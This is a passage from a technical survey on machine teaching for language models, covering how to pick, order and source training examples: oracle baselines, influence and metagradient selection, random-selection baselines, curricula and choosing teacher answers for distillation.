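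The oracle teacher was a classifier trained on balanced photographs, in which the mark was equally common with and without blond hair. It was 91 per cent accurate, and its students' accuracy on balanced photographs rose towards that level. As Bender and colleagues point out, nobody could use this teacher in a real application, because anyone who had the balanced data would train the student on it directly. It does let researchers test the method on a large scale without paying people to judge thousands of images. Human teachers produced similar results in the one comparison Bender and colleagues ran.

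The teacher's judgements were also a better measure of progress than accuracy on ordinary validation photographs, which contained the same misleading mark. As the student's accuracy on balanced photographs rose, the teacher accepted a larger share of alterations as real changes, while accuracy on the validation photographs fell.

### How much of an oracle's advantage a teacher can recover

Some of the gap between a teacher and a privileged oracle may be impossible to close. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much, for decisions such as which medical test to order next on a limited budget. During training, the oracle is given the patient's diagnosis and the results of every test, and it ranks the remaining tests by how much each would reduce a fixed classifier's error. A second model, the policy, learns to copy this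 ranking using only the results obtained so far.

The oracle may order different tests for two patients whose results so far are identical, because it uses results that nobody has obtained yet. A policy without those results cannot copy both choices. By comparing similar cases, Meng and colleagues estimated that the best possible policy would agree with the oracle on only 30 to 53 per cent of decisions, depending on the dataset.

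Despite its low agreement with the oracle, the policy performed well. On brain tumour data, it achieved 90 per cent of the accuracy gain from running every test, at less than a quarter of the cost. A choice that differs from the oracle's can be nearly as good, so it is safer to judge a teacher by its students' results than by how often it agrees with an oracle.

### Searching for a good lesson

When nobody knows which data is best, experimenters can train students on many lessons and keep the one that works best. *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching* (2020) makes this search manageable by limiting the teacher to two sets of probabilities for choosing examples, one for the start of training and one for the end, with a gradual shift between them. The goal is to find the pair that gives the fewest expected errors on examples outside the training pool.

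A search can easily miss the best lesson. Suppose we searched for the oracle's strategy in Task 2 by training 4,800 students on random lessons, about as many students as one learned teacher needed. Even if the exam ranked every lesson perfectly, the best one we found would most likely contain seven of the right sentences. The chance of finding a lesson with at least seven is about 85 per cent, but the chance is only 11 per cent for at least eight and about one in 20,000 for all ten.

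Noise causes the opposite error by making the top-scoring lesson look better than it is. If 100 lessons are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. To correct for this, experimenters can train new students on the top-scoring lesson with new seeds and give them a different exam.

### A score between random and oracle

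Once we have both reference points, we can place a teacher between them:

normalised score = (random − teacher) / (random − oracle).

A score of 0 means the teacher did as well as chance, and 1 means it matched the oracle. Below 0 it did worse than chance, and above 1 it beat the oracle. The formula also works for exams where higher is better, because both differences then change sign.

Take a hypothetical Task 2 teacher whose students reach a perplexity of 20, with a random baseline of 119.0 and an oracle result of 6.82:

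| Scale | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | (119.0 − 20) / (119.0 − 6.82) | 0.88 |
| Logarithm of perplexity | (4.78 − 3.00) / (4.78 − 1.92) | 0.62 |

Log perplexity is the better scale because it is the average loss per token, which training reduces. On this scale, halving the perplexity always counts as the same amount of progress. The perplexity of the teacher's students is still almost three times that of the oracle's students, even though the raw score of 0.88 makes the teacher look nearly as good as the oracle. The raw score is so high because the random baseline is so bad that almost any improvement on it looks large.

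The two reference values in this example are the best average for each strategy, and they come from different seeds. With random and oracle results from the same seed, a perplexity of 20 scores between 0.63 and 0.79 on the logarithmic scale, depending on the seed. It is therefore better to calculate the score separately for each seed, from the students' average loss, and report the range.

The score becomes unreliable when random and oracle teaching give similar results. If random lessons gave a perplexity of 8 and oracle lessons gave 7, a chance difference of 0.5 would move the raw score by half its range.

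### Controls for a fair comparison

All the strategies need the same budget, preferably measured in tokens. In Task 2, ten sentences can contain between 20 and 100 letters, so a teacher with a budget of ten sentences could help its students just by choosing long ones, even if it didn't recognise the right structure.

Comparisons at equal computation have to include the teacher's computation. In Task 2, this means the random strategy also gets 4,800 students and keeps its best lesson. A learned teacher then has to beat a lesson with about seven right sentences, instead of the two in a typical random lesson. If the trained teacher later teaches many students, it is reasonable to divide its training computation among them.

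When a teacher filters documents, most of the computation may go into scoring text that it then rejects. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as scoring the token with a model of the same size. Suppose the teacher is as large as the student and keeps one document in ten. Scoring all the documents then takes more than three times as much computation as training the student once on the ones kept. The computation used for both steps could instead train a student on more than four times as much random text. Comparing the two students at equal data shows whether the teacher picked better text, but it takes a comparison at equal computation to show whether filtering helps more than training on extra random text.

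To measure how much of an improvement comes from the teacher's signal and how much from the rest of the training procedure, Meng and colleagues trained their policy to copy a random ranking. On the brain tumour data, its average accuracy was 76.7 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent when it copied the real oracle. When it copied a weaker oracle that had access to the test results but not the diagnosis, its accuracy was 80.0 per cent. The one-point difference between the two oracles is small compared with the variation of about four points between splits of the data, although the order was the same on all three datasets they tried.

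Worst-case lessons are used to check whether the exam can distinguish good teaching from bad. If it can, students taught with the wrong material should score worse than the oracle's students. In Task 2, the worst-case perplexity was between 42 and 85 times as high as the oracle's, so the exam clearly distinguished the two. These lessons aren't necessarily the worst possible, because they are random draws from the wrong type, and the ten shortest wrong sentences might teach even less.

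### Reference points in natural language

Nobody can be certain which type of ordinary text best teaches a broad skill, but experimenters can design a test for which they know part of the answer. They could mix 200 articles on cardiology with 9,800 on other subjects, test the student on cardiology, and use random draws from the 200 as the oracle. Some of the other articles, such as those on anatomy, would probably help too, so a teacher that chose them would not necessarily be wrong.

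For general training data, the usual reference is the best result so far. Niklaus and colleagues tested an educational-quality filter for web pages. If the lowest-rated pages (8.83) are set to 0 and the mix with rewritten mathematics problems (15.31) to 1, the highest-rated pages (11.82) score 0.46. If someone later found a mix that reached 17, that score would drop to 0.37 although the pages had not changed. The bottom of this scale is also closer to a worst case than to a random baseline, so the filter looks better than it would in a comparison with random pages.

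Experimenters can use small students to search for a collection closer to an oracle's choice, but the best collection for small students may not suit a large one, so they need to train larger students on at least the leading candidates. They also need to check what information the teacher has. If one of two documents does better in the search but the teacher can't tell them apart, a better training method won't help it choose between them, but more information about the documents or the student might.

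## Choosing which examples to show, and in what order

A teacher that selects from an existing pool needs to estimate how much each example would help the student. The direct way is to train students with and without the example, but a pool of 270,000 examples would require 270,000 extra training runs. Methods that need less compute calculate the effect from the student's gradients, train a second model to predict it, or let the teacher try many selections and reinforce the ones that work. All of them need to outperform random selection from the same pool, which takes almost no compute and has proved hard to beat.

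### What one training step does to the exam

The influence of an example is how far the exam loss falls when the student trains on it. Suppose g is the gradient of the student's loss on the training example, g′ is the gradient of its loss on an exam item, and η is the learning rate. For a small step,

fall in exam loss ≈ η × (g · g′),

where the dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. The fall is large when the example pushes the weights in the same direction as the exam item itself would.

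Take a student that predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights are 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error. The intended rule is to add the two inputs. The exam has one item, with inputs 1 and 0 and the answer 1, and its gradient is (−1, 0). The teacher can show either of two examples, and both have the correct answer:

| Example | Gradient | g · g′ | Predicted change in exam loss | Actual change |
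|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1 and 1, answer 2 | (−2, −2) | 2 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Inputs 1 and −2, answer −1 | (1, −2) | −1 | +0.10 | +0.105 |

The second example follows the rule but still makes the exam result worse. If the student's weights were 0.2 and 0.7, the same example would improve the result. An influence score therefore applies to one student at one moment in its training.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, added up this quantity over all the steps that used the example. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. To save computation, they calculated influence only at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training.

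Influence functions, an older approach, estimate how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. This requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the model, so researchers can only approximate it for language models. *ZOIF* (2026) estimates influence without calculating gradients, using only forward passes, in which the model processes text but its weights stay fixed.

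### Selecting fine-tuning data with gradients

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) turned the first-order formula into a method for choosing fine-tuning data. The scores depend on the student's weights, which depend on the data it has trained on, so the method first trains a model briefly on a random 5 per cent of the pool and saves four checkpoints. It calculates a gradient for every example in the pool at each checkpoint, using a set of added weights less than 2 per cent the size of the model, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It does the same for a few sample questions from the target task, then ranks the pool by how similar each example's gradients are to those of the sample questions and keeps the top 5 per cent.

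Xia and colleagues had to correct a bias towards short answers. An answer's gradient is the average over its tokens, and this average tends to be smaller for long answers. When the teacher compared gradients using the plain dot product, it strongly favoured short examples and the students did markedly worse. Dividing each gradient by its size, so that only its direction counted, reduced the problem.

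Training on the selected 5 per cent of a pool of about 270,000 examples often produced a better student than training on the whole pool. A small model could also choose the data for a larger one. Xia and colleagues looked through the selections and found examples that called for the same kind of reasoning as the target task, whereas examples chosen by other methods often matched only its topic or language.

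In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of estimating influence, on grammatical constructions and on facts. They retrained small language models on controlled splits of the data, with between 68 million and 5.6 billion training tokens. Examples with high scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact being tested, and the share that did varied with the setting. A high score is therefore some evidence that an example helps, but weak evidence that the target property is the reason.

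A lower loss on sample questions from the target task doesn't guarantee better answers either. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) sorted a pool of training examples into ten bands by similarity to such questions, then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 500 examples from each band. Similarity measured with LESS gradients reliably predicted the loss on the sample questions, while similarity measured with ordinary text embeddings did not. Yet on four of five tasks, training on the closest band by embeddings produced a better benchmark score than training on the closest band by gradients, despite a much higher loss.

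Nayak and colleagues also found a weakness in the original LESS selection rule. It picks the examples with the highest similarity to any sample question, so a few questions with many close matches can use up most of the budget. Picking the best remaining match for each question in turn worked better, especially with small budgets.

Calculating a gradient for every example in the pool takes a lot of computation. In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) tried LESS on pretraining data for a model with 410 million parameters. LESS used 39 times as much total computation as random selection, and the model's average accuracy was 44.6 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent for random selection.

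### Raters trained through the student's training

Yu and colleagues' own method needs direct measurements on only a small sample of documents. The student first trains on random text for 10,000 steps. Then, for each document in the sample, the student takes one training step on that document, and the program records how the student's loss on a reference set changes. A small language model learns to predict these changes from the text, then scores every document in the pool. The Gumbel top-k method from the ten-sentence experiment then draws a fifth of the pool, favouring high scores. The process repeats every 10,000 steps because which documents are most useful changes as the student learns.

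After 25 billion tokens, the 410-million-parameter student averaged 45.8 per cent accuracy on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.5 per cent with random selection. A 1-billion-parameter student averaged 47.5 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent. Selection took 22 per cent of the total computation for the smaller student and 12 per cent for the larger. Judging by the standard errors for the individual benchmarks, the gains are roughly twice the noise from the choice of test questions. This estimate doesn't account for differences between training runs.

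The method assumes that the influences of separate documents add up. But if two documents are nearly identical, each can look useful even though the second adds little once the student has seen the first. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) therefore scores documents in groups. On a combined benchmark score, its students did 5 per cent better than students trained on documents selected by individual scores, and 10 per cent better than students trained on an already filtered web collection.

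*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trains the rater without measuring documents one by one. The rater scores each document in a batch, and a softmax turns the scores into document weights. The student takes one training step on the weighted batch and another on a new batch. The program then measures the student's loss on held-out text and works backwards through both steps to calculate how each of the rater's parameters affected it. It uses this derivative, called a meta-gradient, to adjust the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

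Meta-gradients are closely related to influence scores. With plain gradient descent and a single step, raising a document's weight lowers the exam loss at a rate of η × (g · g′), the same quantity as before. But the rater is a model that takes text as input, so it can also rate documents it wasn't trained on.

Calian and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter rater for each of three text collections, using eight students with 400 million parameters each. They then filtered the collections and trained new students of up to 1 billion parameters. Discarding 75 per cent of the text worked best on the Pile, the least filtered collection. The best share to discard was 50 per cent for a lightly filtered version of the web collection C4 and only 10 per cent for the standard, cleaner version. Filtering let students match a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text with up to 46.6 per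 cent less computation, even counting the computation used for scoring. Gains on standard C4 were small on average, and some benchmark results got worse.

Training a rater takes about 58 per cent of the computation used to train one 1-billion-parameter model. Even at the highest saving, it takes two training runs to save that much computation.

The low-rated text included garbled characters, scanning errors and long lists of numbers, but also passages in languages other than English. The exam was held-out text from the Pile, which is more than 97 per cent English, so training on other languages did little to improve the score. A developer who wanted a multilingual student would need a different exam.

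DataRater tracks the effect of a document over only two training steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect of each example over the whole training run by working backwards through it. The teacher is a list of how many copies of each example to include. The method trains a student, calculates whether slightly more of each example would have raised or lowered the final loss on the target task, and accordingly adds or removes one copy of each example in a random share of the data. It then repeats the process with a new student.

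They tested the method with Gemma 2B, a small open model, and the same four datasets that Xia and colleagues had used:

| Training data | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by meta-gradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The selection showed signs of overfitting, which isn't surprising when a teacher adjusts 270,679 counts to suit a handful of sample questions. Working backwards through training takes more computation than ordinary training, and the repeated runs have to be done one after another. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data has a predictable effect on the result. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training setups often aren't smooth and had to modify them.

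At the other extreme, *OPUS* (2026) selects examples again at every pretraining step. In one comparison, its student averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, while a student trained on twice as many randomly chosen tokens averaged about 40.

### Learning to teach by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can train a teacher that has no access to the student's gradients. *Learning to Teach* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2018) used it to train teachers for image and text classifiers. The teacher chose which examples to keep from each random batch, based on each example's features, the student's progress so far, and the student's current loss on that example. Unlike ter Hoeve and colleagues' later teacher, it could therefore change its choices as the student learned.

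The teacher's reward was −log(t/T), where t is the number of batches the student needed to reach a set accuracy and T is the maximum allowed. With a maximum of 10,000 batches, the reward was 1.61 if the student needed 2,000 and 0.69 if it needed 5,000.

Fan and colleagues then froze the teacher and used it on new students. To reach a similar accuracy to students without a teacher, these students trained on about 45 per cent as many examples for handwritten digits, 50 per cent for photographs and 75 per cent for film reviews. The teacher also worked for a different kind of student on a different set of images. The teacher's students learned faster than students for whom the same share of examples was discarded at random in each pass through the data, so the gain came from the teacher's choices and not just from discarding data.

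The teachers learned different strategies for different tasks. With images, they discarded more and more of the easy examples as training went on. With film reviews, they moved from easy examples to harder ones. Fan and colleagues suggest this was because the text classifier was harder to train at the start and difficult reviews were more likely to contain noise. A rule that always starts with easy examples would not have adapted to this difference.

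The drawback is that the teacher needs many students, as in the ten-sentence experiment. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (2025) reduces the computation by calculating rewards with a model of 600 million parameters, then using the selected 5 per cent of the data to train one with 1.5 billion. This assumes that the same data suits both models. The paper's baselines include a random search that scores many selections with the same reward and keeps the best.

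### Why random selection is hard to beat

Several studies have found that selection methods have little or no advantage over choosing examples at random. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used published methods to choose 10,000 fine-tuning examples from large, varied pools, and compared the results with those from five random draws. No method consistently beat random selection by more than 1 per cent.

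Many of these methods favour difficult examples, because a student seems to have little to learn from what it already does well. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested five difficulty scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions with two students, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Random selection was consistently competitive with them and often the best.

Pandia and colleagues attributed this to coverage. They sorted the examples into clusters of similar content and compared each cluster's share of the selection with its share of the pool. If 10 per cent of the pool is about travel, a random selection will contain about 10 per cent travel questions, but a selection of the hardest examples may contain almost none. Random selections matched the pool most closely in every comparison. The worse the match, the lower the student's accuracy tended to be, with rank correlations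 from −0.71 to −0.90. They acknowledge that correlation alone can't show that poor coverage caused the low scores.

They also built a teacher that picks one example from each of many small clusters, regardless of difficulty. On the multiple-choice sets it did about as well as random selection. It did better on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a training collection that mixes many subjects and kinds of task, beating random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, losing three and tying one. With 5 per cent of the data, its student scored 62.6 on MMLU, compared with 61.2 for random selection and 62.2 for the full set. But random selection scored higher on code with the same amount of data, 36.5 to 31.8.

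Choosing only difficult examples can fail badly when the student trains on a very small share of the data. A student trained on 1 per cent of Tülu 3, selected using one difficulty score, got 7.5 on BBH, while one trained on a random 1 per cent got 47.4.

Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, reached a similar conclusion about examples of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning on a large and varied set of questions, and smaller students trained on the results. Earlier work had suggested that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough. Li and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B as the student. Training on 1,000 of their examples, drawn at random, gave an average score of 44.7 over four benchmarks, compared with 42.4 and 44.9 for two well-known hand-picked sets of about the same size. The random examples came from a different pool of questions, so the comparison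 can't separate the effect of the pool's quality from that of the selection method.

For larger sets, their results give these averages over the same benchmarks:

| Number of examples | Random | Varied reasoning strategies | Two models disagree on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 47.6 |
| 100,000 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 51.9 |
| 500,000 | 53.5 | 54.8 | 51.6 |

Selecting examples usually raised scores by about one point, while using ten times as many random examples raised them by about four. Disagreement between two models, a sign that a question is hard, was the best selection criterion at 10,000 examples but worse than random selection at 500,000. With a different student, Qwen 2.5 7B, the advantage of choosing examples with varied strategies almost disappeared at the largest dataset size.

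Variety doesn't always help, either. When Li and colleagues took equal numbers of questions from 12 subject areas, the average score was 42.4, four points below random selection of the same number of questions. Equal shares give rare subjects a far larger share of the training set than they have in the pool, which is a poor use of limited examples if the exam rarely draws on those subjects.

### When selection pays

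The benefit of choosing examples carefully depends first on how common useful ones are. If 10,000 examples in a pool of a million are relevant to a narrow exam, a random selection of 1,000 contains about ten of them, while a perfect teacher would select 1,000 relevant examples. When selecting 100,000 examples, random selection finds about 1,000 relevant ones and the perfect teacher finds all 10,000, so the teacher's advantage shrinks from a hundredfold to tenfold. If half the pool were relevant, a perfect teacher could at most double the number found by random selection.

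Nayak and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. Gradient-based selection tended to do best with small budgets, and random selection caught up as the budget grew from 500 to 10,000 examples. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that an upper bound on the advantage over random selection falls as the budget grows. But the results depended on the pool of examples, and with a newer pool, text embeddings matched or beat the gradient method on the benchmarks.

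A noisy pool is also a reason to choose examples deliberately rather than at random, as the DataRater results show. A random sample keeps the pool's proportions, so if three-quarters of the pool is of little use, so is three-quarters of the sample. Random sampling works best when someone has already removed the worst material, as in most of the fine-tuning collections in these studies.

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) calculates that gradient-based selection can't be worthwhile if the selecting model is as large as the student, because scoring the pool takes more compute than training on all of it once. If a model with 135 million parameters instead chooses 5 per cent of a pool for a student with 7 billion, calculating each gradient once adds about 40 per cent to the compute needed to train the student on one pass through the selection. Nayak and colleagues found that models this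 small can choose useful data for larger ones.

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that random selection beat all but two of the methods they tested. The best method, which used text embeddings, needed only about 326,000 examples, or 6 per cent of the pool, to come within 0.1 points of training on everything. But when the computation used for scoring was included, it beat random selection only for selections of roughly that size or larger. The smallest selections may therefore show the largest gain per example and still not justify the computation, unless the developer can reuse the scores for other students or tasks.

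A developer with a fixed amount of computation also has to decide how many different examples to use, since the student can go through a small set several times but may see a large one only once. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) has the teacher learn both how many examples to select and which ones.

### From easy to hard

After choosing its examples, the teacher must also order them. The best-known case for starting with easy ones is *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour, Collobert and Weston, 2009). *Curriculum Learning* defines a curriculum as training that begins with a distribution favouring easy examples and gradually gives harder ones more weight until the distribution matches the full training set. The distribution also becomes more varied throughout. The hope is that starting with a simplified version of the problem moves the student's parameters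 to a good region, from which it can learn to solve the full problem. In one experiment, a language model began with text containing only the most common words, and the permitted vocabulary grew in stages.

Ordering examples from easy to hard requires a measure of difficulty, such as sentence length, the number of rare words or another model's loss. These measures can disagree, since a short line of poetry may be harder to predict than a long legal notice.

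In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), Matiisen, Oliver, Cohen and Schulman avoid defining difficulty in advance. Their teacher picks the task on which the student's score is changing fastest. Suppose that a student is learning addition and has taken the same three exams twice:

| Task | Earlier score | Latest score | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
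| Two-digit numbers | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Five-digit numbers | 2% | 2% | 0 points |

The teacher chooses two-digit addition because the student has almost mastered one-digit addition and is not yet ready to learn five-digit addition. If the one-digit score later drops from 96 to 76 per cent while the student practises something else, that becomes the largest change in score, and the teacher returns to one-digit addition. This is why the rule uses the size of the change, regardless of direction. The teacher also picks other tasks now and then, because otherwise it would never detect when the student is ready for five-digit addition.

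Under this rule, the teacher can treat random changes in the student's score as progress and keep assigning a task the student can't learn. If a student guesses between two answers on each question of a 100-question exam, its score will typically change by five or six points from one exam to the next, even though it has learned nothing. Using longer exams and averaging over several changes reduce the problem, but make the teacher slower to respond.

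### How curricula have fared

Teams in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than about 100 million words, have tried many curricula. These were largely unsuccessful in the first round, in 2023. Curricula were popular again in 2025, but did not produce the winning systems.

Evidence from larger training runs is mixed. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tried five ways of ordering pretraining data and six measures of difficulty. It found that a curriculum can make training more efficient when used as a warm-up before training on randomly ordered data. Because the paper tested so many variations, its best result will look good partly by luck.

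*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared three curricula based on linguistic measures with random order. The students had between 14 million and 410 million parameters, and each trained on 300 billion tokens. They went through the same broad phases of learning in every order. Curricula mainly made training more stable, especially in the smallest models. This may be one reason why a method that looks promising in small experiments might add little for a large student, which can handle difficult text from the start.

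### Problems that give no signal

Difficulty matters more directly in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In pretraining, every token produces a loss and therefore some adjustment to the weights. A common reinforcement learning method has the student answer the same problem several times and compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change.

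With eight attempts per problem, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the student's chance of success on each attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that the problem gives a signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

A teacher that avoids problems that are too easy or nearly impossible for the student wastes far fewer attempts. It has to keep updating its choices as the student improves, because a problem that is nearly impossible now may later be ideal and eventually too easy. If the pool has no suitable problems left, the teacher may be able to invent some.

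Problems that give a strong training signal may not improve the skill being tested. A student that solves half of a set of chess puzzles may learn a lot from them without getting better at the algebra it will be tested on. *GradAlign* (2026) therefore applies the influence formula to reinforcement learning. It estimates the direction in which a small set of trusted validation problems would move the student's weights, then selects the training problems whose updates point most nearly in the same direction. It repeats the selection as the student changes, which produces a curriculum without measuring difficulty.

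### Separating order from selection

Comparing a student trained with a curriculum to one trained without it shows the effect of order alone only if both see the same examples equally often. Many curricula also change which examples the student sees, or how often. When Bengio and colleagues' model began with common words, it skipped text containing rare ones, and a teacher that follows learning progress gives the student much more practice on some tasks than on others. If a student does better under either curriculum, the cause may be the examples it saw rather than their order.

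To separate the effect of choosing examples from the effect of ordering them, we can record everything the teacher shows, including repeats, and train a second student on the same material in random order. A third student trains on a random selection of the same size. If the three students score 67, 66 and 60, choosing the examples added six points and ordering them added one. Fan and colleagues' random control matched how much the teacher discarded but not which examples it kept, so it can't separate these effects.

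Selection and order are harder to separate in reinforcement learning. Shuffling a good sequence of reasoning problems would put some of the hardest ones at the beginning, when the student can't solve them and so gets no signal from them. Whether a problem is worth including therefore depends on when the student sees it.

The learning rate can also distort a comparison. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and if it falls to a tenth of its peak, the same gradient moves the weights only a tenth as far. With an easy-to-hard curriculum, the student therefore takes its smallest steps on the hardest text. If the curriculum does no better than random order, the order may be unhelpful, or the student may have learned too little from the hard text. Repeating the comparison with a constant learning rate would help tell these explanations apart.

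## Fitting the answers to the student

After choosing the questions, a developer has to choose the answers. Several models may have answered each question, or one model may have answered it many times, and the student usually trains on only one or a few of these answers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that answers from a less accurate model often produce a better student than answers from the most accurate model available. Several groups have proposed scores for predicting which answers will suit a particular student.

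### Accurate teachers and good teachers

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 models write long solutions to the same 5,000 maths problems. They trained five students separately on each model's solutions and tested them on four maths benchmarks. These are the average scores for six of the teachers and three of the students:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 14B |
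|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B Thinking | 92.3 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.3 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 85.2 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 82.5 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| Magistral Small | 71.0 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 68.8 |

Qwen 3 30B Thinking was the most accurate of the 11 teachers, but it was not the best teacher for any of the five students. GPT-OSS 120B was 17 points more accurate than Magistral Small, yet all five students scored higher after training on Magistral Small's solutions.

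In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared nine teachers using only questions that all nine had answered correctly. The more accurate teachers still didn't consistently produce better students, so wrong answers in the training data don't explain the inconsistency.

A teacher's writing style can affect the student's accuracy even when the teachers being compared are about equally accurate. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen 3 8B that scored 58.98 and 58.92 per cent. The second had extra training to keep its answers short, and using it as the teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96 to 56.88 per cent. The paper suggests that the smaller student needed intermediate steps that the concise teacher left out.

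### The answer the student finds most probable

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, proposed a simple rule called GRAPE. For each question, it collects answers from several models, calculates how probable each answer is under the student before fine-tuning, and keeps the most probable one. Later papers score an answer of m tokens as

score = (1/m) × the sum of log p(token, given the question and the earlier tokens).

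Dividing by m can change which answer scores higher. A 10-token answer with an average log probability of −1.0 has a total of −10, while a 30-token answer with an average of −0.5 has a total of −15. The short answer has the higher total, but the long one has the higher average.

GRAPE is based on the idea that pretraining gives a student broad abilities, which a small fine-tuning set can damage if it is very unlike the text the student already produces. The student's own answers would be the closest match, but Zhang and colleagues don't recommend training on them because this could reinforce the student's biases and add no knowledge.

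The GRAPE experiments used coding and maths questions, and only answers that had passed a correctness check. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 per cent after training on GRAPE's selection. It averaged 38.8 per cent when all the answers came from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool, and 31.7 per cent with three times as many answers chosen at random. Across all the students, GRAPE's largest gains were 13.8 points over training on the strongest model's answers and 17.3 points over training on the larger random selection.

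Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, applied a similar idea to text that developers usually throw away. During a teacher's own reinforcement learning, the training program records every attempt at a question, along with the attempt's reward and its probability under the teacher. Tiwari and colleagues reused these attempts to train students in two stages:

1. For questions the teacher always got right, the student trained on the attempt with the highest average probability under the teacher.
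2. For questions the teacher sometimes got wrong, the student trained to make a right attempt more probable relative to a wrong one.

Averaged over students and benchmarks, students trained with this recipe scored 0.37 points lower in maths and 0.89 points higher in coding than those trained on new answers from the finished teacher. Students fine-tuned on randomly chosen correct attempts scored 1.95 points lower in maths and 4.44 points lower in coding.

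This method uses the teacher's saved probabilities instead of the student's. The two models often rank attempts similarly, and reusing the saved probabilities avoids scoring the whole archive again for each new student. Scoring with the student, as GRAPE does, raised results on 500 competition problems by a further 1.05 and 1.23 points with two teachers, but didn't help in coding. Tiwari and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so differences of about a point may come from the random seed.

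### Scoring one step at a time

Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal Is in the Steps*, tested GRAPE's score on much longer solutions, with more than 12,000 tokens. The score worked when all the solutions came from one teacher. They divided QwQ 32B's solutions into thirds by score and trained a student on each third. The student's average accuracy was 32.0 per cent with the least probable third, 34.9 with the middle third and 38.2 with the most probable. Accuracy before training was 35.3 per cent, so the least probable solutions made the student worse.

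The score ranked three teachers wrongly. Solutions from Qwen 3 32B had the highest average probability and produced the worst students, while QwQ 32B's solutions produced the best.

Just and colleagues trace the error to repetition. In one solution, the answer 177 appears three times. The student gives its last digit a probability of 16 per cent the first time, 90 per cent the second and 99.99 per cent the third. The digit's average log probability is −1.83 for the first appearance and −0.64 across all three, although the repetition adds no reasoning. A wordy teacher can therefore get a high score by restating results, and stock phrases such as "Okay" and "So" have a similar effect.

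Their alternative splits a solution into steps and calculates the average log probability of each step, given only the question and a few preceding steps. It then averages over the steps, so a long step counts no more than a short one. To test it, they took 817 questions with correct solutions from all three teachers and chose one solution for each:

| Selection rule | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
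| No training | 35.3% | 44.5% |
| Random | 40.7% | 65.1% |
| Most probable as a whole | 41.2% | 63.2% |
| Least probable step by step | 39.9% | 62.3% |
| Most probable step by step | 44.0% | 72.6% |

When each step's context grew to half or three-quarters of the preceding steps, the ranking of the teachers returned to the wrong order, which supports the paper's explanation. With a short context, however, the score can't detect an early mistake if the later steps follow correctly from it.

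They also argue that students learn reusable steps rather than whole solutions. Their evidence is that steps in test solutions had an average similarity of 0.935 to steps in the training data, compared with 0.760 for whole solutions. This evidence is weak because a short passage of algebra will have a near match in almost any large maths collection, whatever the student has learned from it.

Local scoring did less well with a larger group of teachers. Yang and colleagues report both scores for six teachers with Qwen 2.5 7B as the student, and the two scores rank the teachers identically. Qwen 3 8B produced the best student but ranked below Magistral Small and Nemotron Super. GPT-OSS 20B, whose solutions were the least probable, produced the worst student, so the best teacher's solutions were neither the most nor the least familiar to the student.

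Yang and colleagues therefore combine two measurements. The surprisal of a token is the student's loss on it, and its rank is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens. Their score for a solution is

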